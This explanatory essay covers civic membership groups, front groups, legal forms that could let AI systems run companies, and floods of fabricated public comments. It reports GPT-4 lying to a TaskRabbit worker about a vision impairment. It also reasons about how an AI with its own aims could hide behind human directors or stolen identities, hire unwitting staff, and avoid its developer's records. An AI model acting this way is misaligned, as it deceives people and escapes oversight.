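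Skocpol gives several reasons for the change. Many of the old federations separated men from women and Black people from white people, which became harder to defend. Educated women who had run local branches took paid jobs. As Congress hired more staff and took on more subjects, activists wanted offices nearby. Professionals became less interested in working their way up through local lodges. Grants and mailing lists let a founder build a national group without persuading anyone to attend a meeting. Skocpol quotes researchers who observed that executives like members who join by mail because these members "contribute without 'meddling'".

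The American Prospect's *The Pressure Elite* (1992) likewise describes groups that use membership mainly to raise money. AARP, the organization for older Americans, had about 33 million members when Skocpol wrote, but only 5 to 10 per cent took part in local chapters. It started in 1958 with help from an insurance company and grew by offering discounts.

Other writers emphasize different causes. Robert Putnam, author of *Bowling Alone*, blames television for keeping people at home, according to the review *Diminished Democracy by Theda Skocpol*. *Washington Monthly* emphasizes money from the Ford Foundation and other large donors, which helped liberals build groups of lawyers and professional advocates. If this money was the main cause, the donors changed a whole field without trying to silence anyone. But they may have been responding to a change already under way.

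Skocpol's account may also exaggerate how much the role of members declined. New membership groups kept forming as the old lodges declined. McCarthy (2005) found that about a quarter of local social movement groups in the United States belonged to national organizations, and that most of these affiliates still worked to mobilize members. *Replacing Members with Managers* (Walker, McCarthy and Baumgartner, 2011) tested directly whether advocacy groups without members had displaced groups with members, and found no sign that they had.

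The Wilson Quarterly's *The Democracy Deficit* summarizes a later article in which Skocpol credits professional groups with bringing expertise and the voices of women and minorities into policymaking. She still thinks the shift from the old federations to these groups left most Americans less well represented.

### Why people join, and what they supply

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups struggle to recruit even people who agree with them. Suppose a campaign could win $500 for each of 10,000 workers, whether or not they pay the $50 dues. If one worker's dues raise the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, the $50 payment adds only 50 cents to what that worker can expect to receive, so a self-interested worker will let others pay.

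Olson concluded that large groups need either compulsion or benefits that only members can get, such as insurance or a journal. Lobbying can then be a by-product, because people join for the insurance and their dues also pay for a lobbyist. AARP fits this pattern well. Such groups are vulnerable to a rich sponsor, which can offer cheaper insurance and charge no dues.

But people also join because others are joining, or because they would be ashamed not to. Friedman, an economist who studies labor history, shows that unions grow in short bursts. In Australia, 39 per cent of all membership growth came in ten of the 83 years he examined. Insurance benefits don't change fast enough to explain these bursts, although new laws and economic booms might.

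*How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), by the political scientist Hahrie Han, examines what keeps people active after they join. It compares local chapters of two American associations, one for environmentalists and one for doctors, where some chapters had many active members and others had few. Some chapters had what Han calls lone wolves, who did the research and wrote the official comments themselves. Others had mobilizers, who asked as many people as possible to do something quick, such as sign a petition. Organizers gave people responsibilities, put them in teams and taught them to lead. The most active chapters combined mobilizing with organizing.

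Han's comparison suggests why efficient staff can weaken a group, though it can't completely rule out that keen members attract good organizers. If an employee books the hall, writes the speech and phones the newspaper, the event may go better, but volunteers lose a reason to meet and a chance to learn how to do those jobs. In the Kenya trial, too, outside help brought in better-educated leaders without making members more active.

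Active members can do things for a group that staff can't, such as voting against a politician, filling a hearing or refusing to work. They can also persuade each other to keep going when a campaign becomes unpleasant, since someone who has promised to join a picket line will find it hard to stay home if a neighbor is waiting there. The Goodyear strikers needed this kind of loyalty to each other to go without pay for five weeks.

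### Working Families for Wal-Mart

Walker's *Grassroots for Hire* describes an industry of consultants who recruit members of the public to campaign for corporate clients and offer them incentives to take part. The public relations firm Edelman did similar work for Wal-Mart, creating Working Families for Wal-Mart in 2005, as Siers-Poisson reports in *Wal-Mart Gives up Pretense of Independent Group*. The group was part of "Candidate Wal-Mart", Edelman's wider effort to repair the company's image, according to Hudson (2006) in *A Look Behind the Wal-Mart PR Machine*.

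The group's first leader was Ira Combs Jr., a Michigan bishop. SourceWatch's *Working Families for Wal-Mart* quotes him saying that friends from George W. Bush's 2004 campaign had phoned to ask whether he knew of anything good Wal-Mart was doing locally. The group also paid for a couple to drive across the country in a motor home, stopping at Wal-Mart parking lots and blogging about the trip. The blog did not properly disclose who was behind it, and one of the couple was a Washington Post photographer. Farsetta notes in *Front Group's Fake Blog Just One of Wal-Mart's Recent Woes* that Edelman's chief executive apologized. Wal-Mart eventually stopped pretending that the group was independent.

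Millions of people shopped at Wal-Mart, so the company didn't need to invent people who liked its stores. But liking low prices gave shoppers no reason to attend a meeting or defend the group when reporters asked who was paying for it. The group had a sponsor and a public relations firm, and it could be embarrassed if either was exposed. If members had built the group themselves, they could at least have explained why they were there.

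Wal-Mart's opponents also relied on paid campaigners. Two unions funded Wake Up Walmart and Wal-Mart Watch from 2005 to 2011 but failed to unionize the stores. Labor Pains, an anti-union website, concludes that the workers weren't interested. Human Rights Watch instead points to Wal-Mart's tactics, which included spying on organizers and improving conditions when a union appeared. In three of the four cases Human Rights Watch examined, labor authorities found that the company had broken the law. The paid campaigners could criticize Wal-Mart but could not protect workers from their managers.

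### Cheaper staff work

AI tools make some of this staff work much cheaper, and small groups may gain more than sponsors do. A volunteer group can get research it couldn't afford before, while a company that already employs ten researchers just saves money. The effects probably depend on the task.

| Task | Sponsor with paid staff | Small independent group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research, drafting and translation | Cheaper versions of work it could already buy | Work that volunteers had no time or skill to do |
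| Routine questions and complaints | Can serve many more people | Faster help, if someone can check the answers |
| Minutes, records and reminders | Small saving | Volunteers get some evenings back |
| Persuading people to attend or strike | Little change | Little change, unless volunteers use the time to talk to people |
| Correcting someone's pay | Only if the sponsor controls the pay | Still needs the employer to agree |

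At Goodyear, 1,500 paid hours a month would have allowed about 40 hours for each of 448 cases a year, or less after counting the representatives' other work. AI tools could probably have looked up earlier decisions and drafted the paperwork in minutes. Litchfield would then have had less reason to limit the representatives' hours, but they would still have needed his signature to change a rule.

Until now, a sponsor that wanted to help a million people individually had to hire thousands of staff or settle for discounts and newsletters. AI tools make staff work cheaper, so a sponsor could offer everyone help with rent disputes, benefit claims or medical bills, and independent advice groups might lose the people who now come to them. An AI system acting for itself could do the same if it had enough money and computing power, though this is an inference from what human sponsors have done.

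Such a sponsor would have users and their contact details, but few of the users would know each other. If it asked a million of them to write to an official, some would, but it would have much more trouble getting them to strike. This matters little to a sponsor that only wants to keep people from organizing, because it doesn't need them to act.

An independent group can also displace its own members by using AI. If the drivers' club had AI tools, its treasurer could handle pay complaints in an evening and spend the rest of the week visiting drivers who had stopped coming. But the club could also cancel its monthly meetings because the software had already answered everyone's questions. Researchers could find out which is more common by giving AI tools to a random half of the local groups that apply for them. After a year, they could compare how many people attended meetings or did a regular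 job for their group, with and without the tools.

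## Organizations founded or run by AI systems

The delivery company's center for drivers had five employees and a company to sign its lease. An AI system could try to open a similar center itself, because a client asked it to or because it had aims of its own. That center would be an AI-run organization, in which an AI system makes the main decisions and does most of the daily work, even if official documents name humans in those roles.

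The table lists what such a group would need and whether an AI system could get each item at the end of 2026. The answers for cases where no human client is helping are inferences.

| What the group needs | Can an AI system get it? |
| --- | --- |
| Email, a website and social media accounts | Yes, though some sites ask for proof of identity |
| A cryptocurrency wallet | Yes, without anyone's permission |
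| A bank account | Yes, if a person passes the identity check |
| A company | Yes, with a human or corporate owner; lawyers disagree about whether it could do without one |
| A nonprofit corporation | Only with human directors |
| Money | Yes, though so far mostly from people who knew they were giving to an AI |
| Staff | Probably, because people take remote work from employers they have never met |
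| A public face | An invented expert can publish articles, but a hearing needs a real person |

Several of these require a person to lend a name, but that person doesn't have to run the group or even know that an AI system does. American states generally require a nonprofit corporation to have human directors, and many require at least three. The directors are supposed to use their own judgment, but three busy volunteers could easily approve whatever a manager they have never met emails them.

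### Companies without human members

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the law professor Shawn Bayern thinks a company may not need any humans. Software can hold bitcoin, so it can do business without a bank account in someone's name. But it lacks legal personality, the capacity to own property, sign contracts and sue in one's own name. Bayern proposes putting the software in control of a limited liability company (LLC), because an LLC's founders can write most of its internal rules themselves.

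A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member, or owner. She signs an agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides, gives the company some money, and resigns. If the company survives her resignation, it can still rent an office and hire people, and nobody has the right to overrule the program.

The founder's resignation is the weak point, because some state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, such as 90 days. A later version avoids this by using two LLCs. The founder writes the same agreement for both, makes each company a member of the other, and then resigns. This leaves each company with a member but no human members.

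LoPucki (2021), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts that companies could exist without human controllers but argues that they would make AI much more dangerous, partly because governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. Bayern's essay quotes LoPucki's warning that the "survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting the argument's premises, but it answers legal objections and leaves the benefits and dangers for another time.

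One such objection is that some person will always keep the formal power to change the company's rules. Bayern (2019) replies that this power can have little practical effect. If an LLC had thousands of members who could act only unanimously, they would be hardly more able to stop the program than if the company had no members. He adds that one permissive state would probably be enough, because other states generally let a company's home state decide how the company is governed.

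Bayern's reply is convincing about who would control the company from day to day, but less so about what would happen after the company cheated someone. A judge who found no owner or director to question would probably look for a reason to close the company or freeze its money.

An AI system could usually run a campaign group without Bayern's method. It could use an ordinary LLC with the help of one cooperative person, and an official who read the group's letters wouldn't notice any difference. The method would mainly help if the system couldn't find such a person, or if that person might later take the money.

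### New legal forms in Delaware and Wyoming

Delaware, the legal home of more than 2 million companies, may create a special type of legal entity for companies that AI agents manage. The draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), calls this entity an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). Spotlight Delaware (2026) reports that legislators won't consider the proposal until 2027.

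An AIC could own property, sign contracts and go to court at its AI agent's direction. Its single member, either a person or a Delaware company, would have to keep enough capital in it and be able to shut the agent down. A state committee would choose which companies to admit for trials of up to two years. Each company would have to include "AIC" or the full phrase in its name, and tell its business partners who its member was and that Delaware did not endorse it.

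The draft also presumes that an AI agent intended any consequence that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. Intent often matters in cases such as fraud, and this presumption would make it hard for an AIC to escape a claim by arguing that software doesn't intend anything.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, argue that banning AI-run companies would drive them offshore, while giving them a legal form gives people someone to sue. Both have an interest in the proposal. Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing it. Patibanda-Sanchez is secretary of state of Delaware, which already gets about a third of its revenue from company taxes and fees.

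Their argument is strong for a supplier whose AI-run customer hasn't paid, but weaker for an independent group that competes with an AIC. The disclosure duties protect organizations that do business with the AIC, so a legislator who received its letters might learn nothing beyond its name. Companies' applications would not be public records either, so a rival group could not request them to find out who was behind the AIC.

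The draft would suit a human client better than an AI system with its own aims. It defines an AI agent as software that pursues "specific, predetermined goals", and applicants must name a human contact. But an AIC's member can be another company, so the contact might not know who set those goals.

The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2024) lets nonprofit groups that coordinate through software become legal entities, known as DUNAs. According to CryptoSlate, a DUNA needs at least 100 members who have joined by mutual consent for a common nonprofit purpose. Counsel Stack's *Capacity to assert and defend; standing* (2026) explains that a DUNA can also take part in government proceedings in its own name, which would be useful to a campaign group.

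The act does not put software in charge, because a DUNA's administrator must be "a person, whether or not a member" (Wyoming Legislature, 2026) and acts at the members' direction. Wyoming generally counts companies as persons, so an AI system might try to fill the membership with 100 shell companies. But a court could well doubt that companies with a single controller had joined by mutual consent.

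An AI system would also have little reason to go to this trouble. The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* requires only two members for an ordinary unincorporated nonprofit association. Under the Legislature's *Unincorporated nonprofit associations-amendments*, a DUNA that falls below 100 members can automatically become one.

### Laws that deny AI legal personality

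Other states have tried to bar AI systems from legal personhood in advance. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine state legislatures that have introduced or passed such bills. Idaho passed one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House approved another by 94 to 2 in March 2026. AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that Tennessee's governor signed one that April, but The Regulatory Review still listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June.

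Utah's law forbids courts and government bodies from recognizing AI as a legal person, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. This wouldn't stop an AI system from running an ordinary LLC, which is already a legal person and can own the money and sign the contracts while the AI system makes the decisions.

An Ohio bill would go further by voiding any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager of a company, according to the Ohio General Assembly text. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission says the bill would also prevent AI systems from owning or controlling property. LegiList's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* (2025) lists it as in committee. Even if the bill passed, a human manager could still follow an AI system's instructions every time, and the state would have trouble finding out.

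The Regulatory Review objects that such laws often also declare that AI systems can't be conscious, which permanently closes a question researchers are still studying. That is a reasonable concern about how people should treat AI systems, but it has little to do with who can run a campaign group, since companies have legal personality and nobody thinks they are conscious.

### Agents that form companies and hold money

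Patibanda-Sanchez said AI agents could raise money or buy companies but probably could not start an LLC, because the process has various "human touches", according to Government Technology. But in May 2026 the company ClawBank claimed that its agent, Manfred, had formed Aineko LLC in Ohio without direct instruction and got a tax number for it, JBizNews reports.

Manfred also had an American bank account, a cryptocurrency wallet and an account on X, according to TradeBytes' *AI agent forms its own company, gets ready to trade crypto* (2026). ClawBank's developer, Justice Conder, had built Manfred to trade cryptocurrency, though it could not yet do so. ClawBank sells financial services for AI agents, so it benefits from the story. Griffin (2026) thinks the achievement was an agent completing the whole process, but points out that American law still ties ownership and liability to people or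 registered entities. The agent's work was clerical, since it filed the forms for a company its developer had planned.

*AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) announced that Meow, a business banking service, would let a customer's AI agent form an LLC and open a bank account for it in one conversation. Meow's *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* describes a fifteen-minute process that includes naming the company's owner and checking that person's identity. The customer's main company then owns every agent's LLC.

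This makes it cheap for a human client to create a legal entity for each new campaign. An AI system acting for itself would still have to pass the identity check. It could pay a willing person to do this or use a stolen identity, as human fraudsters do.

An AI system can also attract money itself. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on X. Someone then created a cryptocurrency based on its jokes, Truth Terminal promoted the coin, and the tokens people sent to its wallet were soon worth millions of dollars on paper. Its developer, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallet and vetted the posts, so he could have stopped it from spending anything. Andreessen and the token buyers knew Truth Terminal was a chatbot, and many of them were drawn to it for that reason.

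### Raising money for charity

AI agents have had less success with a more ordinary fundraising campaign. The nonprofit Sage runs AI Village, a project that gives AI agents computers, a group chat and a shared goal. In April 2025 Sage told four agents to raise as much money for charity as they could. Digital Watch's *Virtual AI agents tested in social good experiment* reports that they raised $257 in their first week. By the end they had raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, according to AI Village's *Season 1 Recap*.

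A year later, much more capable agents raised only $510. Tekofsky explains in *More capable AI, less money raised* that most of the 2025 donations came from people watching the project, and fewer people were excited to watch the second time. The public could also join the chat and help the agents in 2025, but not in 2026.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability, because Sage changed the rules and the novelty had worn off. But it suggests that much of the 2025 total depended on human help and curiosity. An AI system that didn't disclose that it was an AI would lose donors who wanted to support an AI experiment, but it might gain others who would have deleted an appeal from a machine. This is an inference, since the agents campaigned openly.

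They also annoyed people. Willison describes how the programmer Rob Pike was furious to receive an unsolicited email, signed as coming from an AI Village agent, that thanked him for his contributions to computing. A group whose members know each other might have asked whether he would want a thank-you email from an AI.

The agents had some success getting people to do things offline. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase* includes a toolkit for organizing park cleanups that draws on the project's own cleanup of Devoe Park. The agents made many decisions about how to carry out their tasks, but Sage decided when they ran and gave them most of their goals, so it was still their sponsor.

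### An AI-rights group with an AI co-founder

The United Foundation of AI Rights, or UFAIR, looks more like an AI-run advocacy group. UFAIR (2025) describes itself as a nonprofit that Michael Samadi founded with an AI named Maya. It campaigns for AI systems to have rights such as keeping their memories. Stanford CodeX's *United Foundation for AI Rights* places it in Houston and, as of August 2026, lists it as active.

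Samadi, a Texas businessman, started UFAIR after conversations with ChatGPT (Crouse, 2025, *Debate About AI Rights and Welfare Includes Concerns About Mental Health Risks*). The group claimed to consist of three humans and seven AIs, and told The Guardian that it had formed at the AIs' request. According to Futurism's *Everybody Hurts*, all seven AIs ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and an AI named Maya wrote all or part of some of the group's blog posts.

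It is hard to know how much Maya influenced Samadi. A chatbot can suggest founding an organization, and people do take chatbots' advice. But chatbots of that kind only replied when someone wrote to them, so Samadi decided when to ask, which answers to publish and whether to act on them. OpenAI could also withdraw the model, and briefly did when it released GPT-5. The evidence therefore supports calling Maya a writer for UFAIR, and perhaps an inspiration, but not its director.

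Unlike a front group, which hides who runs it, UFAIR also advertises its AI founders. It does this because they help its argument, which gives it a reason to exaggerate their role. An AI system that secretly ran a tenants' association would have a strong reason to credit its work to the human treasurer.

### Staff who don't know their employer

An AI system could hire people without revealing that it was an AI. In a safety test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that keeps bots out of websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. Researchers had set the task and helped the model use the website, but the worker's responses were genuine.

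A Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 is better evidence that people would work for a hidden employer for months than one small job is. Its operators set up the Social Research Center, which claimed to study Latin America's Indian diaspora and the region's relations with India. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they appear to have controlled it through an invented person.

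The center recruited people in Latin America to do research, apparently without telling them about the Russian connection. OpenAI concluded that they worked in good faith, and much of what the center published seems to have been their original research. The wider operation tried to damage Ukraine's reputation and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Its operators also faked leaked documents, and some of their false claims spread far enough that officials denied them.

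The operation was not AI-run. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their bosses, and that AI-generated fakes were a minority of the work. The Russians sometimes took credit for events they had not caused, so they may have exaggerated their account of the center too.

Still, the researchers apparently did competent work on instructions from someone who did not exist. A hidden AI sponsor could write the same instructions, so it could probably get similar work from similar people if it could pay them. This inference is uncertain because the Russian operators could turn to human colleagues and an existing organization when something went wrong, and an AI sponsor might not have either.

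Honest researchers also made the Social Research Center more credible, because they could have confirmed that they worked there. Another Russian-linked front, the International Burke Institute, took a cheaper approach. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, the institute's website listed at least three of the council's current and former experts as affiliates, though none of them had heard of it. Anyone could have discovered this by emailing them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* found that many of the institute's articles were copies of real academic work.

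Invented people can also represent an organization for a while. An Iranian campaign used ChatGPT to polish articles by seven fake journalists and pitch them to editors, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of them. The Middle East Monitor alone published at least 21. The fake journalists needed only an email address and a plausible article, whereas a drivers' center would eventually need someone to meet the drivers.

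OpenAI could investigate both campaigns because the operators used its product. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that using ChatGPT as a shortcut had helped get the Russians caught. An AI system running on its developer's computers would also leave records there, but someone would have to look at them. A copy running elsewhere would not leave records with the developer, but it would have to pay for its computers.

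### How well AI systems do the work

Businesses already use AI agents for some of the office work that a small group needs. Spotlight Delaware reports that some companies announcing layoffs have cited agents that replace customer service staff, support engineers and managers. These announcements don't prove that the agents do the job well, since a company may find it easier to credit AI than to admit that sales are falling.

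AI systems can also write well enough for a public campaign. Linvill told NPR that AI had made the Iranian articles seem authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar operation would have struggled to do this a few years ago. But people ran that campaign, so its success is weak evidence that an AI system could plan one.

A campaign group may not need flawless work. Human volunteers make mistakes too, and a letter to the county about bus stops can still persuade an official to look at the problem even if one detail is wrong.

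Other mistakes would do more harm. Kevin Bhimani, a software engineer who works on AI agents at the University of Delaware, told Spotlight Delaware that an agent might email the wrong person, delete a whole database or disclose data to people who shouldn't have it. He was describing possible errors and did not measure how often agents make them. If an AI-run drivers' center mistakenly sent its file of pay complaints to the delivery company, the drivers who had complained might lose shifts.

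A human client could insist on approving sensitive messages before they went out. Without such a client, an AI system would have to catch any errors in them itself or rely on its staff, who might not know enough about the group to notice them.

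## Large numbers of AI-written messages to officials

An AI-run center for delivery drivers would need money, staff and someone to meet the drivers. Sending the county 20,000 letters about delivery companies takes much less, and it could stop officials from noticing the 200 letters from the drivers' club.

### Fear, friction and flooding

In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts distinguishes three ways the Chinese government controls information. Fear means threatening to punish people for what they say or read. Friction means making information slower or more expensive to get, for example by blocking a website so people need special software to open it. Flooding means publishing so much other material that people stop looking for the information or can't find it.

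Fear depends on police and courts, and friction depends on controlling a network or a large platform, which few private sponsors do. Flooding doesn't require a state, because anyone can publish posts or send letters.

Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Roberts studied flooding in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (2017), using leaked emails from the internet propaganda office in Zhanggong, a district in southeastern China. The emails contained more than 43,000 fabricated posts, and nearly all the writers worked for government agencies. The researchers used these posts to estimate that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year, but this figure is uncertain because it rests mainly on data from one district.

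The posts rarely argued with the government's critics. Most praised China or its revolutionary heroes, and they came in bursts when protests seemed likely. The researchers estimated that about one in 178 posts on commercial social media was fabricated. If the government had spread its posts evenly, ordinary users would still have written more than 99 per cent of what people saw, so the timing probably mattered more than the total. A sponsor would find it easier to flood a county board with messages, because the board announces the date of its vote and usually gets very little mail.

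### The genuine share

Suppose an office receives *g* genuine messages and *f* fabricated ones. The genuine share is

*g* / (*g* + *f*)

A message is fabricated if its supposed author doesn't exist or never agreed to it. A message drafted by an AI tool counts as genuine if the person whose name is on it read it and agreed to it.

The table shows how the share falls for the drivers' club, which sent 200 genuine letters. The last column uses a price of 49 cents a letter, roughly what American broadband companies paid for each fake comment in 2017.

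| Fabricated letters | Genuine share | Cost to the sponsor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | $0 |
| 200 | 50% | $98 |
| 1,800 | 10% | $882 |
| 19,800 | 1% | $9,702 |

The club can't easily reverse this. Against 19,800 fabricated letters, it would need 2,200 genuine ones, eleven times as many as it sent, to get its share back to 10 per cent.

The harm depends on how officials use the letters. If the club's 200 letters support a rule on drivers' pay and the fabricated ones oppose it, an official who counts letters will find 99 against the rule for every one in favor. An official who only wants to know the best arguments on each side could still learn them from the club, as long as somebody reads its letters.

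### How many letters an office can read

Suppose two members of staff have 40 hours each to read the mail before a vote, and each letter takes two minutes. They can read 2,400 letters. If more arrive, the share they can read is

2,400 / (*g* + *f*)

If 1,800 fabricated letters arrive alongside the club's 200, the staff can read all 2,000, though only a tenth are genuine. If 19,800 arrive, the staff can read 12 per cent of the total. If they pick letters at random, they will read about 24 of the club's. Even the first fabricated letter reduces the club's share of the total, but the staff can read all of the club's letters until the total passes 2,400.

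Staff don't really pick letters at random and might start with those from organizations they know, which would protect an established group and hurt a new one. They can also put identical letters in one pile and read a single copy, so 19,800 copies of a form letter would take them hardly any longer than one. AI tools help a sponsor most here, because they can word every letter differently.

The office could use AI tools too. At one letter a second, software could summarize 20,000 letters in under six hours, and the staff could then look closely at any argument that seemed new. That would mostly solve the reading problem, but it wouldn't change the share of letters that are genuine. Although software can sort letters by argument, it often can't tell from the text of a letter whether the named sender agreed to send it.

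### Floods that did not need AI-written text

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality, a set of rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports that the state's attorney general found nearly 18 million of them to be fake.

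Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments in favor of repeal. That is about 49 cents per comment, or slightly less per message if we include the half a million fake letters to Congress. The insurers in 1985 spent about three dollars per piece of mail, not adjusted for inflation.

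The other side had at least as many fake comments. One 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality, and the attorney general's office could not trace the source of another 1.6 million. The two sides' fakes would nearly have cancelled out in a simple tally, but every fake from either side reduced the share of comments that were genuine.

Broadband for America hired companies called lead generators to sign people up for its campaign, and writing was not its main expense. The lead generators copied names and addresses they already had and claimed that the people had agreed. One used information stolen in a data breach. Three of the companies later agreed to pay $4.4 million, slightly more than the whole campaign had cost. The broadband companies escaped penalties, Arbel reports, because the attorney general found no evidence that they directly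 knew about the fraud. She did find that the organizers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's role.

These fakes were crude. Only 6 per cent of the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38 per cent of the total, according to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner. An FCC employee could have dealt with about 8 million comments by reading seven of them. If every comment had been worded differently, reading those 8 million at two minutes each would have taken around 275,000 hours, a year's full-time work for more than 130 people.

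The FCC did repeal the rules, but it had proposed the repeal before the comments came in, so the comments are unlikely to have caused it. According to the campaign's internal documents, the organizers had the more modest aim of giving the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

In October 2023 the British health department asked the public about its plans to phase out smoking and restrict vaping, and noticed in time that many of the responses were fake. A study by Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, announced in University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), found that the department had classed 76 per cent of the responses as coming from bots. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), the department flagged 90,835 of the 118,756 responses, leaving 27,921, or 23.5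 per cent, as genuine.

Over 99.9 per cent of the flagged responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Counting them would have changed the headline result, but the department left them out of its analysis (also reported in Bowthorpe, 2026, *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*). The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* then described respondents as strongly in favor of banning disposable vapes, and the ban went ahead.

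There is little evidence that the senders used AI, although the press called them "AI bots". None of the flagged responses contained written text, and all but two answered exactly three questions. A simple script could have ticked those boxes. Maani and Gilmore could not identify the sender or check how the department flagged bots, so some real people's responses may have been excluded along with the fake ones.

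Sponsors could sometimes inflate the number of public comments without sending large numbers of messages. The form on regulations.gov, where Americans comment on federal rules, used to let anyone who attached a file state how many people they represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the public count. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on one proposal, where the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the true number was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site removed the question in September 2026.

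### CiviClick and the Southern California air district

The best-documented case of mass comments involving an AI platform occurred at the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Los Angeles and surrounding counties. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reprints the Los Angeles Times investigation that exposed it.

After almost two years of work, the district's staff had proposed two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have set sales targets for electric models and charged manufacturers, distributors and installers fees starting at $100 for a gas furnace and $50 for a gas water heater. Residents could still have bought gas appliances. The district expected the rules to prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma. Environmental groups such as the Coalition for Clean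 Air supported the rules. The Southern California Gas Company, several associations of estate agents and some chambers of commerce opposed them.

Before the vote in June 2025, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. An agenda item usually gets only a handful of comments. Public records and the district's staff confirmed that the emails came through CiviClick, a Washington company that describes itself as "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform".

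The district's cybersecurity team wrote to a few of the supposed senders to ask whether they had sent or authorized a message. Of the five who replied, two said they had and three said they knew nothing about it.

Three denials are enough to show that something went wrong, but five replies are too few to tell how often. Even if the five were a random sample of the senders, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of unauthorized messages would run from about 15 to 95 per cent, or roughly 3,000 to 19,000 of the 20,000. The five may also have been unusual, since people who never wrote to the district might be especially likely to reply out of alarm, or to delete the question as a scam. The district said it had too few replies to reach a conclusion.

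CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, gave a trade publication a more ordinary account. He said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database of advocates, and that this "grueling" work had produced the 20,000 messages. If each participant sent one message, about one in 25 of the people contacted took part. But the campaign was meant to help residents write directly to board members, and if the software sent a copy of each message to all 12 who voted, fewer than 1,700 participants would have been enough.

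The AI's role is also unclear. CiviClick's website offers AI help with writing customized letters instead of form letters, but the company did not answer the Times's questions about this campaign. If its software only reworded letters for people who had agreed to send them, most of the messages would be genuine by the definition above. The denials suggest that some of the named senders had not agreed, but a company can put a name on a letter without permission whether or not AI wrote it.

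Matt Klink, a consultant, took credit for the campaign. He said the district had poorly explained what the rules would cost, and that CiviClick had made it easy for residents to object. He did not say who had paid. Klink is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include the gas company's owner, Sempra. This connection raises the question of whether Sempra was involved, but the firm has more than 100 clients, and Klink also runs his own company.

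The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision, and the vote was close enough that two members changing sides would have reversed it. But the board was under several other pressures at the same time:

| Pressure on the board | Why it could have mattered without the emails |
| --- | --- |
| A legal threat from Bill Essayli, a federal prosecutor | In the weeks before the vote he warned that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances |
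| An earlier court defeat | In 2023 a federal appeals court struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings |
| Other organizations | Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents |
| Residents | About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, and many were worried about costs |

The headline's claim that the comments "swayed" the decision is plausible, but the evidence doesn't establish it. Essayli's threat alone could have persuaded a cautious member to vote no, and some members may have opposed the rules from the beginning. No comparable board faced the same pressures without the emails, which makes their effect hard to isolate. Records of how each member planned to vote before and after the emails arrived would help, but Essayli's warning came during the same weeks, so it could also explain any change.

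Even if the emails changed no votes, they probably hurt the supporters' groups. The groups' letters made up a tiny part of the inbox, and the board's staff spent time investigating the emails. But people also came to the meeting with signs such as "Clean Air Saves Lives", and software can't easily crowd out people who attend in person.

### Speak4 and the calls for an investigation

A similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area was much smaller. CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents’ Identities*, a Sierra Club press release, describes emails sent to Bay Area Air District board members through Speak4, another platform with AI features. The Common Sense Coalition (not Common Sense Media) sponsored the campaign. The Bay Area Council, a business group whose members include Chevron and Phillips 66, backs the coalition.

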